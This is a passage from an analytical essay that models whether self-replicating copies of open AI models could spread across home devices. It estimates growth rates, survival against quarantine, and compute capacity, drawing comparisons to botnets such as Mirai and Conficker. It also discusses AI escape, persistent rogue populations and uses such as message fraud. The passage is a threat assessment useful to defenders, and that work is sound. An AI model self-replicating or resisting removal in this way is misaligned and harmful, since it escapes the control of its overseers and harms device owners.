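| 9B | 40 hours | 33% | 3.5 days | 5 days |
| 9B | 40 hours | 6% | 19 days | 28 days |
| 26B | 71 hours | 33% | 6 days | 9 days |
| 26B | 150 hours | 33% | 13 days | 19 days |
| 26B | 150 hours | 6% | 72 days | 104 days |

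The 84% is Qwen3.5-9B's best success rate at setting up a model when it had notes from earlier generations and could already use the devices. The 6% is the rate in the last round of Air and colleagues' chain of separate tests. Even the slowest population in the table grows if its copies last four months.

The chance of success could rise quickly. In the Palisade tests, the success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81%. At 40 hours per attempt, the same rise would cut the break-even lifetime from 28 days to two. No model small enough to run on household hardware has yet improved that much on the same test.

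The estimated time per attempt could be too high or too low. Zhou and Freeman used unoptimized software, so better software would shorten it. But their estimates cover only setting up the model, and a copy also has to find a device and get into it. Suppose only one device in 20 is open to attack. If a copy can rule out each of the other 19 in an hour, an attempt takes 59 hours instead of 40, and copies have to last about a week. If a slower model takes ten hours to rule each one out, copies have to last 29 days.

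### Would copies last long enough?

Past infections suggest a range of values for *d*. Conficker's decline of about 3% a month corresponds to an average lifetime of about 33 months. For Mirai, losing 58% of infections in 14 days without a warning corresponds to 16 days, and losing 92% with quarantine to 5.5 days, if infections disappear at a steady rate. At 40 hours per attempt, these lifetimes give very different results:

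| Copies disappear as fast as | If 33% of attempts succeed | If 6% of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Doubles every 3.5 days | Doubles every 20 days |
| Mirai, no warning | Doubles every 5 days | Halves every 27 days |
| Mirai, with quarantine | Doubles every 39 days | Halves every 5 days |

Conficker's 3% is a net figure, and the worm could still infect new machines, so individual infections probably disappeared faster than that.

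With a 33% success rate, quarantine nearly stops growth, but the population would shrink only if the success rate were also slightly lower or cleaning slightly faster. With a 6% success rate, the population shrinks even if providers do nothing, as long as a restart removes the copy, as it does with Mirai. Whether copies survive a restart therefore matters about as much as how well they spread.

Copies on gaming PCs would be discovered sooner but can make each attempt much faster. An attempt takes two hours: half an hour of work by the model and an hour and a half to upload a 27B model. At a 6% success rate, a copy needs about 33 hours of running time to replace itself, or a week if the graphics card is free for five hours a day. A copy could do this before the PC's owner noticed it, but only if it could reach enough PCs with a suitable card. Nobody has measured how many it could reach.

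A new population can also die out through bad luck. If copies succeed and disappear at random at these rates, a population that starts from one copy eventually dies out with probability

*d* ÷ (*s* ÷ *T*)

as long as that is below 1. With a 33% success rate, the probability is 31% at the rate for Mirai without warnings and 91% with quarantine. Starting with ten copies lowers these to almost zero and 39%. Someone who releases a population on purpose can start with as many copies as they can afford, which is another reason that deliberate release is more dangerous than an accident with one machine.

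### A copy that needs 15 boxes

These figures are too optimistic for the 26B model, because if each box is online 95% of the time, all 15 boxes in a group are online at once only 46% of the time. Work that takes 71 to 150 hours without interruptions would then take 153 to 324 hours. At a 33% success rate, a copy would have to last 19 to 41 days to break even.

A copy split across 15 boxes also loses a box 15 times as often as a single device would fail. If each box lasts 16 days on average, the group loses one about every 26 hours, which is less time than it takes to set up the model. An incomplete model can't work out how to repair itself. Ordinary software could move the missing piece to a spare box, but the group would need to have spares ready. If boxes lasted as long as Conficker infections, the group would lose one only about every 67 days, and repair would be much easier.

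### How much computing two million boxes provide

Two million boxes, roughly the size of the Kimwolf botnet, would make about 133,000 groups of 15. At 0.39 tokens per second each, the groups would generate 52,000 tokens per second in total. According to Huxiu, Zhou and Freeman equate this to about 40 of Nvidia's H100 datacenter chips, which works out to 1,300 tokens per second per chip. At $1 to $2 an hour per chip, renting the same capacity would cost $40 to $80 an hour.

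That assumes every group is always online. If each box is online 95% of the time, the total falls to about 24,000 tokens per second, or 19 H100s. Huxiu adds that organizing so many devices creates overhead. However, the estimate seems to assume that each group works on one task at a time. If a group could keep all its boxes busy with different tasks, the total might rise to as much as 600 H100s.

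Almost any ordinary computer is a better host than a TV box. *Running Gemma 4 26B at 5 tokens/sec on a 13-year-old Xeon* (Findley, 2026) describes running the same 26B model on an old storage server that cost less than $300 and has no GPU. The server generated 5.2 tokens per second, as much as 200 of the TV boxes combined. It processed input at only about 16 tokens per second, so an agent given 10,000 tokens of instructions and command results would wait about ten minutes before generating anything.

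Graphics cards are faster still. *Three 'e-waste' Nvidia V100s hit 100 tokens per second on Qwen 3.6* (Downing, 2026) describes a home-built machine that cost $1,042 and used three discarded server GPUs to run a 35B model at about 100 tokens per second. The 15 TV boxes cost $825 and were about 250 times slower, even with a smaller model. Few homes have discarded server GPUs, but about 1,200 gaming PCs would match two million TV boxes if each ran the 26B model at 45 tokens per second, a typical speed for an RTX 4090. If the cards were free for only five hours a day, it would take about 5,500 PCs.

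The number of such PCs a population could get is uncertain. The Crackonosh miner infected 222,000 computers. If 5% of them had a good enough graphics card, which is a guess, that would be about 11,000 hosts. For comparison, xAI opened its Colossus datacenter in 2024 with 100,000 H100s, and companies have built larger sites since.

| Hardware | Tokens per second with the 26B model | H100 equivalents |
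|---|---|---|
| 2 million TV boxes, always online | 52,000 | 40 |
| 2 million TV boxes, each online 95% of the time | 24,000 | 19 |
| 11,000 gaming PCs, five hours a day | 100,000 | 80 |
| 100,000 gaming PCs, five hours a day | 940,000 | 720 |
| Colossus as it opened in 2024 | 130 million | 100,000 |

Matching Colossus would take 2.9 million gaming PCs running day and night, or 14 million running for five hours a day. That is a large share of all home machines that can run a leading small model comfortably. These figures somewhat understate what gaming PCs can do, because a graphics card produces more text in total when it handles several tasks at once. Doing so might multiply their output several times, but 100,000 PCs would still produce far less than Colossus.

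### Lasting a long time without being powerful

A population can therefore be very hard to remove yet have less computing power than a small company. It could not train a competitive model, which takes many thousands of chips with fast connections between them. It must also use some of its computing power to replace lost copies. With a 33% success rate and an average lifetime of 16 days, copies spend 31% of their time on this. If providers quarantine infected customers, that rises to 91%.

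But a lot of harm takes hardly any computing. NotPetya, a conventional worm with no AI model to run, caused more than $10 billion in damage in 2017, as Guan and colleagues note. Flooding a website with traffic takes many internet connections but almost no computing. In March 2026, the US Justice Department announced action against four botnets that had infected more than three million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. 凤凰网's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026) reports that their operators used the devices for hundreds of thousands of attacks, some combined with extortion.

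Infected devices can also hide where traffic comes from. According to Krebs on Security, the manufacturer behind the XCPE botnet sold criminals access to its customers' TV boxes and installed the criminals' malware on them. A rogue population could sell similar services without running a language model on most of its devices.

Fraud by message needs only a little more computing. Two million boxes, together producing 52,000 tokens per second, could write about 16 million personal messages of 200 words every day. Each message would take 11 minutes, which is fast enough for email. A 26B model can write a convincing message, so this may be the most worrying use of such slow hardware.

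According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months, swarms of more powerful but misaligned agents might use persistent botnets to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The capacity figures suggest that TV boxes could not run such agents, but the boxes could provide internet connections and places to hide while the agents ran in datacenters. Damage on that scale would then depend on computers that somebody can still switch off, though ordinary malware left on the boxes could keep causing trouble.

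### What the formula leaves out

No population can keep doubling forever, because it runs out of machines. If there is room for *K* copies in total and *N* already exist, a simple correction is

net growth per day = (*s* ÷ *T*) × (1 − *N* ÷ *K*) − *d*

As the population grows, more of its attempts to spread hit machines that already have a copy. The population levels off when new copies only replace lost ones. With a 33% success rate, it levels off at 69% of *K* if copies last 16 days, and at only 9% if providers quarantine infected customers. Guan and colleagues' worm wasted fewer attempts because its copies recognized and skipped machines that other copies had already taken, but that doesn't create new targets.

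*K* depends on the hardware the model needs. *Import AI 432* (Clark, 2025) describes an experiment with malware that used a language model on the victim's own machine. Clark considered the lack of suitable chips a meaningful constraint, since the technique worked only on high-end workstations and new PCs with dedicated AI hardware. This constraint appears to be weakening, because Findley's server ran a mixture-of-experts model at a tolerable speed without a graphics card. That could greatly increase the number of possible hosts, but most of the new ones would be slow.

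TV boxes also seem to be worth more to criminals than to a rogue AI. ThreatRoundup's *GreedyRat Turns Cheap Android TV Boxes Into a Bandwidth Black Market* (2026) summarizes an investigation by the security company XLab into a botnet that rents out infected boxes' internet connections. The botnet may earn about $70,000 a month, and one of its accounts alone had more than 450,000 active devices, which works out to at most 16 cents per device per month. If two million boxes can replace 40 rented H100s, the computing in each box is worth about 2 cents a month. A gang would therefore have good reason to remove an AI that slowed down its boxes. GreedyRat also infected boxes through at least one manufacturer's own software update, a route that an AI population would find hard to compete with.

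Finally, the formula assumes defenders never learn. In practice, they repair flaws, recognize copies more quickly and warn each other. Suppose copies last 16 days and start with a 33% success rate, but defenders' repairs halve that rate every 30 days. The population grows about 16-fold over 50 days and then shrinks. Without those repairs, it would grow more than 900-fold in the same time.

Slow growth gives defenders time to respond. Mirai infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day in 2016 and passed 600,000 that November, according to 凤凰网. An AI population that started from one copy and doubled every 3.5 days would need eight weeks to reach 65,000. But defenders can use that time only if they notice the population, which would be small for most of it, with only 64 copies after three weeks.

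Defenders would also have to keep removing copies after a success. If they removed 99% of copies but the rest kept doubling every five days, the population would return to its old size in just over a month. An AI population might also learn, for example from notices of newly discovered flaws, as Guan and colleagues' worm did. The population's success rate might then fall more slowly than in this example, or rise for a while.
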